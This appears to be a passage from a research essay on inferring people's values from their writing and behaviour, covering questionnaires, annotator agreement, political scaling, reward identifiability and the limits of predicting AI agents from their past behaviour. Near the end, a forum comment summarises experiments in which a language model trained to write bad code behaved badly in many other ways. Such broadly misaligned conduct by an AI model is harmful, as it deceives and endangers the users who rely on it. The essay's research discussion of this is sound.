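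Fischer and colleagues then applied the dictionary to stories. When 106 students in New Zealand wrote about a positive experience and a great challenge in their lives, the average correlation with their questionnaires was 0.07. In a second sample of 152 people, it was 0.12. When 150 people made up stories about ambiguous prompts, it was 0.01. Achievement was also more prominent in the life stories than in the questionnaires, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to the kind of episode people pick as important. Asking about a great challenge would probably also bring out words about achievement, whatever the writer values.

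### Letting a language model fill in the questionnaire

Language models can use context that word counts ignore. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, writing an average of about 159 messages each. A language model then predicted from each person's chats how they would answer a 57-item values questionnaire, and the researchers compared these predictions with the person's own answers. The questionnaire covers 19 values, a finer division of Schwartz's ten.

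On a six-point scale, the model gave the same answer as the person 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Agreement varied a lot between values. The last column below is a weighted kappa, which penalizes larger gaps between answers more heavily. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
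| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Concern for equality and justice | 57% | 0.35 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Power through wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Freedom of thought | 75% | 0.01 |

Freedom of thought is near the top of one column and at the bottom of the other. This can happen when nearly everyone rates a value highly, because a model that gives everyone a high rating will usually be close, even if it uses no information about the individual. The low correlation is also partly due to the questionnaire. People's answers to the three items on freedom of thought had a reliability of only 0.18, and the model's had 0.05, so even if both measured the same value, the expected correlation would be about 0.1.

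The study's main result, a correlation of about 0.58 across values, may have the same weakness. Most people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so anyone who guesses the usual order will match most profiles fairly well. For example, the profiles that the Personal Values Dictionary produced from Facebook text had an average correlation of 0.33 with people's own, but only 0.10 after a correction for the average profile. In a separate study, people's judgments of the values of someone they knew well had a correlation of 0.66 after that correction.

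Some errors came from what the chats left out. One man rated the importance of his country's security at 5 out of 6, and the model rated it at 2 because he had never mentioned it. Another participant rated the importance of wealth at 5, and the model rated it at 2, citing a cheap kebab he had enjoyed for lunch. The first man began to agree with the model's reasoning after he saw it. Yun and colleagues treat this as a warning about persuasive explanations. It also matters for method, because a second measure is no longer independent once people have seen the first.

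When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 75% preferred the one based on their questionnaire and 25% the one based on their chats. Some who preferred the chat-based chart had misread questions on the questionnaire, and one said that Koreans like herself tend to pick the middle of any scale. In another test, a model answered open questions in each participant's voice, and participants rated how much the answers sounded like them. Converted to percentages, the ratings averaged 77% for answers based on chats, 73% for answers based on the questionnaire and 51% for answers based on random values. With 20 people, we can conclude little from the difference between 77% and 73%. The chat-based answers could also imitate a person's style, which may have raised their ratings.

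Tests that use simulated writers can give much better results. *EAVIT* (2025) took people's answers to ten questions in the World Values Survey and used virtual individuals with those answers to generate opinions. A value detector then recovered the answers from the opinions with high consistency. The paper suggests that text people already produce could therefore replace questionnaires. But the opinions were generated from the survey answers, so the result shows that a detector can recover values that were used to generate the text. What real people write also depends on their jobs, their audiences and what they would rather not say.

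Developers still seem to rely on questionnaires to measure people's values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapted a model's advice to individual people. They used a language model to judge which values a request involved, but took each person's priorities from a 57-item questionnaire.

### From some of a person's values to the rest

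Inferring people's values is difficult even when they state some of them outright. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2025) presents IndieValueCatalog, a dataset of World Values Survey answers rewritten as plain statements. A model read some of a person's statements and predicted that person's judgements on other questions. Leading models at the time were only 55% to 65% accurate. Demographic information wasn't enough to describe someone's values precisely either.

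These statements express values directly, so irony, topic or an unknown mixing function can't explain the errors. Either the models missed existing patterns, or knowing some of a person's values leaves much of the rest uncertain. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right, and stronger models might do better. If the second is right, an observer needs text that bears on every value of interest.

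### Do readers see the same values in a text?

To train a value detector, developers usually need people to label the values that texts express. In the largest such study covered here, *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans each rated 30 social media posts, from a pool of 5,211, on the 19 values. Two people's ratings of the same post had an average correlation of 0.20. All the raters of one post, which said that not all disabilities are visible, agreed that it expressed concern for equality and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility.

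The low figure partly reflects the measure. Most ratings are zero, and two people who each see a single, different value in a post get a correlation slightly below zero even though they agree about the other 17. Epstein and colleagues therefore advise using these correlations only to compare methods:

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
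| Another person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.29 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual rater | 0.33 |

The adjustment used each rater's answers to 25 extra questions, so part of the disagreement must come from stable differences between raters. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and the security of society, how strongly raters held a value predicted how much of it they saw in posts, so a label is evidence about the rater as well as the writer. Averaging over many raters removes their individual quirks but keeps whatever they have in common. Nobody asked the writers what they valued, so a detector that matched the average rater perfectly would still only measure how posts come across to readers.

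Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, found even less agreement. Five people labelled 50 short explanations that Dutch residents had given for their choices about local energy policy. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.51 on the topic and 0.01 on the values. The sample is tiny, and the labellers had 20 categories of values to choose from. The contrast is still worrying, because labels can steer a model towards the right hidden factor only if the labellers agree on what that factor is.

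Other studies report far higher agreement. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had GPT-4o name the value behind each option in dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit. Two of the researchers then checked 800 of these labels. They accepted 92%, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.83. But they judged whether a proposed label was appropriate, and several labels may be appropriate for one option. For example, "stability" and "family" could both be acceptable labels for staying in a small town, and two readers who accept both might have chosen different ones if they had named the value themselves.

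### Political position, where votes provide a check

Political position is the best-tested case, because legislators both speak and vote. The classic method is Wordfish, which the political scientists Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch introduced in 2008. It uses only word counts. The number of times author $i$ uses word $j$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_{ij}$, where

$$\log\lambda_{ij}=\alpha_i+\psi_j+\beta_j\,\omega_i .$$

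Here $\alpha_i$ adjusts for how much author $i$ writes, $\psi_j$ adjusts for how common word $j$ is, and $\omega_i$ is the author's position. The weight $\beta_j$ measures how strongly use of the word depends on position. If "freedom" has a weight of 0.5, an author at 1 uses it $e^{0.5\times 2}\approx 2.7$ times as often as an author at −1 who writes the same amount.

Word counts alone don't determine the scale's zero point, unit or direction. Adding 3 to every position adds $3\beta_j$ to the exponent for each word, but lowering $\psi_j$ by the same amount cancels it. The exponent also stays the same if every position is doubled and every weight halved, or if the signs of both are reversed. Users therefore set the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, and specify that one author is to the left of another. They also set one author's $\alpha_i$ to 0, because adding a constant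 to every $\alpha_i$ and subtracting it from every $\psi_j$ leaves the exponent unchanged. Using a single dimension avoids the problem of rotation, which would return if a second were added.

These constraints fix the zero, the unit and the direction of the line, but they don't ensure that it runs from the political left to the right. Wordfish finds whichever dimension best accounts for differences in word use. If some members of parliament mostly discuss farming and others banking, that dimension may well run from farming to banking. Declaring a socialist to be on the left wouldn't help, since it would only decide which end to call "left".

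In 2016, Benjamin Lauderdale and Alexander Herzog estimated speakers' positions separately within each debate, where everyone is discussing roughly the same subject, and then combined the results. In the Irish parliament, the main dimension they found ran from government to opposition, with ministers further toward the government end than backbenchers. This pattern in speech is real and stable, but it presumably reflects the job of defending the government more than what ministers care about. In the US Senate, positions estimated from speeches correlated moderately with positions based on votes within each party. The parties also overlapped more in their speeches than in their votes.

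Comparing members of the same party is a much harder test than comparing members of different parties. Suppose two equally large parties have average positions of −1 and 1 on a scale based on votes, and members of each vary around their party's average with a standard deviation of 0.3. A method that identified only each speaker's party from the text would have a correlation of 0.96 with the vote-based positions across both parties.

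In 2025, Junsol Kim, James Evans and Aaron Schein looked for political position inside three open language models. They prompted each model to write from the perspective of named US lawmakers and trained linear classifiers, or probes, to predict the lawmakers' vote-based scores from the model's activations. Probes on some parts of the models, mostly in the middle layers, predicted the scores well. The same probes also predicted the slant of news outlets when the models wrote in the outlets' style, although the researchers had trained them only on lawmakers. This result is better evidence that the models represent political position than the fit to the votes, because it shows that the probes don't just tell lawmakers apart.

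But the models worked from the lawmakers' names, not from anything they had written, so the probes may pick up reputations learned from news reports and encyclopedias in the training data. The votes also served as the probes' training labels, which determine the direction any probe finds. Party leaders, constituents and bargains influence votes too, so votes don't purely reflect values.

### Using what people say to interpret what they do

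So far, the second measure has served as a check. Economists also have a way to combine two measures that doesn't require either to be accurate. People often don't do what they say they would, so Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use the statements only to sort people into types, and then look at what each type does.

Suppose half the population is keen on work and half is reluctant. When ill, 30% of keen workers retire and 80% of reluctant ones do, so if everyone fell ill, 55% would retire. But suppose reluctant workers make up 80% of those who are actually ill. Then 70% of ill people retire, and an observer who doesn't know each worker's type would overestimate the effect of illness.

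Now add a survey from before anyone fell ill, which asked people how likely they would be to retire in poor health. Keen workers said 20% and reluctant ones 60%. Both forecasts are wrong, but they separate the types. The observer can work out the retirement rate among ill people who gave each answer, 30% and 80%, and average the two using the shares in the whole population. In general, with $D=1$ for retiring, $X$ for health and $P$ for the survey answers, the rate if everyone had health $x$ is

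$$\mu(x)=\int E[D\mid X=x,\,P=p]\;dF_P(p),$$

where $F_P$ is the distribution of answers in the whole population.

This requires the survey and the decisions to come from the same people. If they come from different samples, the observer knows that 70% of ill people retire and that 80% of ill people are reluctant workers, but not which of them retire. All the keen workers might retire, or none of them, so the answer is only partially identified and could be anywhere from 44% to 81%.

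Méango and colleagues applied the method to American data on health and work. People's stated expectations implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates from people's behavior were smaller, and the combined estimates were close to the estimates from behavior. Under the researchers' assumptions, exaggeration in people's forecasts mattered more than hidden differences between healthy and ill people.

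One of those assumptions is that the hidden type explains any link between who falls ill and how people would choose. Another is that people of different types give different answers (formally, the map from the type $\eta$ to the answers is one-to-one). The second assumption fails if embarrassment leads reluctant workers to say 20% too. Everyone then gives the same answer, so the sorting has no effect and the estimate goes back to 70%. This failure wouldn't be visible in the data, because two types who answer alike look like one type.

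This is an identifiability assumption, like the assumption in nonlinear ICA that the mixing function is invertible, but it applies to the survey instead of the text. An observer could try to use people's writings as the survey, but would then have to assume that writers who will act differently also write differently. The two writers who condemned lying in 8% of their texts violate that assumption, because they wrote alike but would behave differently in a new job.

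Even when the assumption holds, the method sorts people into types but doesn't show what each type values. If keen workers had all said 60% and reluctant ones 20%, the sorting would have worked equally well and the estimate would still be 55%. An observer who took the answers at face value would mistake each group for the other.

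## When does the remaining ambiguity change what one should do?

An ambiguity is harmless for a particular purpose if the best action is the same under every explanation that fits the data. In the retirement example, mistaking keen workers for reluctant ones wouldn't matter to someone budgeting for pensions, because the overall estimate would still be right. But it would matter to someone deciding which workers to offer early retirement.

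### What a use can tolerate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this idea into a test. Let $f(R)$ be everything that unlimited data of some kind would reveal if the true reward function were $R$. Let $g(R)$ be what the observer wants to work out, such as the best action. The data are good enough for that use if, for every pair of reward functions,

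$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

A source's ambiguity is the set of changes to the reward function that would leave its data the same. The source is good enough for a given use when all of these changes fall within the use's tolerance, meaning that they also leave the answer the same.

The table applies this test to three changes in the rewards that people assign to replies:

| Use | Add 5 to every reply to one prompt | Double one person's rewards | Change the gaps but keep the order |
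|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one person's favourite reply to a prompt | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Choose between gambles over those replies | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful |
| Compare replies to different prompts | Harmful | Harmless | Harmless |
| Pick the reply with the highest total across several people | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |

Votes on pairs of replies can't detect the first change, so they can't be used to compare replies to different prompts. The third change matters for gambles. If three replies are worth 0, 4 and 10, an even chance of getting the best or the worst is worth 5, which is more than the middle reply. If the middle reply is worth 6, the gamble is worth less than the middle reply, though the order of the three is the same. Judges who always picked the better reply would reveal only this order. Skalse and colleagues point out that judges who sometimes err also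 reveal the size of the gaps in value between replies through how often they err, but only if the observer knows exactly how the errors depend on the gaps.

Some ambiguities from nonlinear ICA and language-model representations are harmless by this test. Suppose a person's reward for a text with honesty $h$ and loyalty $l$ is $0.8h+0.3l$. An observer who can recover only the sum and the difference of the two features can write the same reward as

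$$0.55(h+l)+0.25(h-l),$$

and will rank every text correctly. But the observer couldn't follow an instruction such as "never give up honesty for loyalty", because that requires knowing which feature is which. The sign-flipped explanation of a writer is harmless for predicting what she will write, but anyone who used it to help her would do the opposite of what she wants.

Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each detects a change that the other misses. Skalse and colleagues add that most sources they studied miss similar changes as long as the environment stays the same.

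### Moving reward from one step to another

When people act in several steps, an observer may not be able to tell which step they value. The standard example is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each situation $s$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ measures patience: a reward one step later counts $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now.

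Suppose a journalist can publish a story at once for a reward of 5, or check it first for a reward of 0 and then publish it for a reward of 6. With $\gamma=0.9$, the total for checking first is $0.9\times6=5.4$, so she checks. Now let $\Phi$ be −100 once she has checked the story and 0 otherwise. The reward for checking becomes −90 and the reward for publishing afterwards becomes 106, but the total is still $-90+0.9\times106=5.4$. Under the first set of rewards she doesn't mind checking, and under the second she hates it but loves publishing a checked story. She makes the same choices under both, even if she chooses noisily. Doubling all three rewards wouldn't change which option is best either.

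*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how much a person's behaviour reveals about their reward function. If the person follows a known model of noisy choice, an observer can recover the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the action's average reward. Neither change affects how plans rank, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same.

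### When a harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

If an assistant acts for the journalist with a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the two explanations lead to different choices. Under the first, checking is worth 5.34, so the assistant checks the story. Under the second, checking is worth $-90+0.89\times106=4.34$, so the assistant publishes at once. Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the discount factor, however small, can have this effect unless actions make no difference to what happens next. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that acting on the wrong one loses little reward. Once the discount factor changes, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour are at the maximum distance from each other.

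This is a worst case over all reward functions, including very strange ones. In the example, the advice changes only if $\Phi$ is below −34. Assuming that no step is worth more than four times as much as publishing immediately would rule out such values, and the assistant would then check the story under every remaining explanation. This assumption doesn't come from the data, but it is much weaker than assuming the exact rewards.

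A change in the consequences of actions can cause a similar problem. Suppose a charity sends each donation to a food bank or an animal shelter with equal probability, and a woman's letters show that a donation is worth 5 to her. The food bank might be worth 10 and the shelter 0, or the other way round. If the shelter closes and every donation goes to the food bank, a donation is worth either 10 or 0 to her, and we can't tell which from the letters. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any expected reward. In Skalse and Abate's example, two reward functions agree when the ground is slippery but send an agent in opposite directions when it is dry.

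Evidence from a second environment can help. If the woman values donations at 8 when the food bank gets 80% of them, then the food bank must be worth 10 and the shelter 0, and the observer can work out what any other split is worth to her. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of ways to infer preferences from behaviour, cites a more general 2022 proof that what the observer learns carries over to new environments if the observed ones differ in enough independent ways, even if the reward function isn't fully identified.

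### When the model of behaviour is wrong

So far we have assumed the observer knows how people turn rewards into choices. Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the observer can be about this and still reach the right conclusions. If the observer assumes that people always choose the best option, any error in that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions. With the noisy-choice model, the observer still ranks all plans correctly even if wrong about the person's overall sensitivity $\beta$, and still finds the best actions if the person takes every action sometimes and the best one most often.

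An observer who can identify a person's best action in familiar choices may still get new ones wrong. Suppose an honest reply is worth 1 more to her than a dishonest one, and a loyal reply 1 more than a disloyal one. She chooses more carefully when honesty is at stake ($\beta=2$) than when loyalty is ($\beta=1$), so she gives the honest reply 88% of the time and the loyal reply 73% of the time. An observer who assumes $\beta=1$ throughout will infer that honesty is worth 2 to her and loyalty 1. These values give the right recommendation when only one of the two is at stake, but when they conflict, the observer will recommend honesty although she is indifferent.

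Under every standard model, even a slight error about the discount factor or the probable consequences of actions can make the distance between the inferred and the true reward about half the maximum or more. This is a serious problem for inferring human values, because the standard models assume a constant discount factor, and Skalse and Abate cite a large literature suggesting that people don't discount that way. An error about consequences resembles the dam problem, where the observer didn't know how likely the letter writers thought the harm was.

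Skalse and Abate also show that a tiny error in the observed behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This result is less worrying, because their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, and they acknowledge that such people are unlikely.

### Acting on a range of weights

If the data leave a range of possible values, an observer can work with the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes how economists do this. They first find every value that could have produced the observed distribution, using as few assumptions as possible. Then they add assumptions in stages and report how much each one shrinks the set.

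Suppose a writer's weight on honesty is $w$ and her weight on loyalty is $1-w$. She condemns lying in 30% of her texts and disloyalty in 30%. As in the lying example, each rate is a weight multiplied by how often the occasion arises, so each weight must be at least 0.3. $w$ could therefore be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, however much she writes.

An assistant now has to choose one of three actions for her. Regret is how much worse an action is than the best one available, given her true weights.

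| Action | Honesty | Loyalty | Worth if $w=0.3$ | Worth if $w=0.5$ | Worth if $w=0.7$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

C is best only if $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, but it is never far from the best. An assistant who wants to limit the largest possible regret should choose C, even though the writer's weights remain uncertain.

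If the assistant also learns that each kind of occasion arises in at most two-thirds of her texts, each weight must be at least $0.3/(2/3)=0.45$. Then $w$ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and C is best throughout that range, so the ambiguity no longer matters. The assistant doesn't need an exact count of occasions, and even a limit of three-quarters would have been enough.

Instead of limiting the largest regret, one could reasonably act on the average of a bounded set of the reward functions that fit the behaviour, as Lazzati (2025) proposes in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. With $w$ between 0.3 and 0.7, the average $w$ is 0.5, which also favours C. But if C scored only 0.45 on each value, averaging would favour A or B, while C would still have the lowest maximum regret, at 0.25.

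An average also depends on how the observer describes the range. The ratio of the honesty weight to the loyalty weight runs from 3/7 to 7/3. The midpoint of that range corresponds to $w=0.58$, which favours A over B. The midpoint of the inverse ratio, loyalty to honesty, favours B. The data don't determine which average to use.

New options can also make a harmless ambiguity matter again. Suppose $w$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, and someone offers a fourth action that scores 3 on honesty and −2 on loyalty. It beats the original C if $w$ is above 0.52 and loses to it if $w$ is below 0.52. The range was narrow enough to settle the choice among the three moderate actions, but it doesn't settle the choice once this more extreme action is added.

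### How far past behaviour limits future behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how precisely an observer can predict what an AI system will do in a new setting from its past behaviour. They assume that the system chooses the action it expects to work best, that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the old setting, and that the observer can see the outcome it is trying to achieve.

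In the paper's main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. In the old setting, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. Among them, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half. Then all patients start taking a second drug that brings their blood pressure into that range. The old data don't show how the other 60% will respond, so treatment 1 could work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. Treatment 1's advantage is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8, and the observer can't predict which treatment the system will choose. If more than two-thirds of patients had been in that range from the start, with the same success rates, the system would have had to choose treatment 1.

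Data from several settings tighten these bounds. But if the system is told that something about the patients will change, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues also prove that we can't tell from a system's behaviour whether it believes its decision would have served someone equally well if that person had belonged to another group.

The same reasoning gives a range for the writer who met a lie in 10% of her texts and condemned it 80% of the time. If she takes a job in which every text deals with a lie, the old texts guarantee only that her rate of condemnation will be between 8% and 98%, because they don't show how she would treat a lie on the 90% of occasions when none came up. The earlier prediction of 80% rested on the assumption that she would treat new lies like the old ones. That seems reasonable if the lies are similar, but less so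 if her new job is defending liars in court.

For human values, the assumption that the observer can see the goal is the hardest to accept. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system with its own measure of health. When the official measure shows that a patient is healthy, the system's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, behaviour gives no information about which treatment the system will prefer. A reader of someone's letters may be closer to that case, since the reader is trying to find out the writer's goals.

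### Would simpler values help?

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that an AI system can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of quantities that drive behaviour. It relies on a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which the number of demonstrations a system needs to learn from an expert grows in proportion to $k\log(2k/\delta)$, where $k$ is the number of features that matter and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. The post estimates that complex values would take at least 20 billion demonstrations and that simple ones would take about 200 times fewer. That ratio is plausible, since going from 1,000 features to ten with $\delta=0.05$ reduces the number by a factor of 177.

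The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not the minimum, so it doesn't support the claim that learning complex values is hopeless. It also applies to matching the expert's performance when the features are already known, which a system can do without identifying the expert's reward function.

In the comments, one reader cited experiments in which training a language model to write bad code made it behave badly in many other ways. Researchers can often control this behavior with one or a few directions in the model's activity, which the reader took as evidence that values are low-dimensional. A second reader objected that such a direction only shows where something falls on a scale of goodness the model has already learned. A model may also have a single direction for elephants, but one number wouldn't explain elephants to someone who had never heard of them. The first reader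 replied that fairly small models contain a decent idea of goodness along with much other information, so it can't be enormously complex. Both points seem right, but the second reader's matters more here, because an observer who starts from text has to learn the scale as well as the position on it.

The post also suggests a way to test whether values have about ten dimensions. If they do, predictions of a person's judgements should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and only slowly after that. But predictions would also stop improving if further comparisons couldn't distinguish between the remaining explanations of those judgements, as in the Deep Value Benchmark.

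If values have few dimensions, inferring them takes less data, but that doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. In the lying example, each writer has only one value, yet even unlimited text can't separate how much a writer cares from the occasions they face. Simpler values would help identification in one way, because nonlinear ICA needs fewer contexts when there are fewer hidden factors. But those factors also include beliefs and circumstances, and the post's argument about evolution gives no reason to think those are few.
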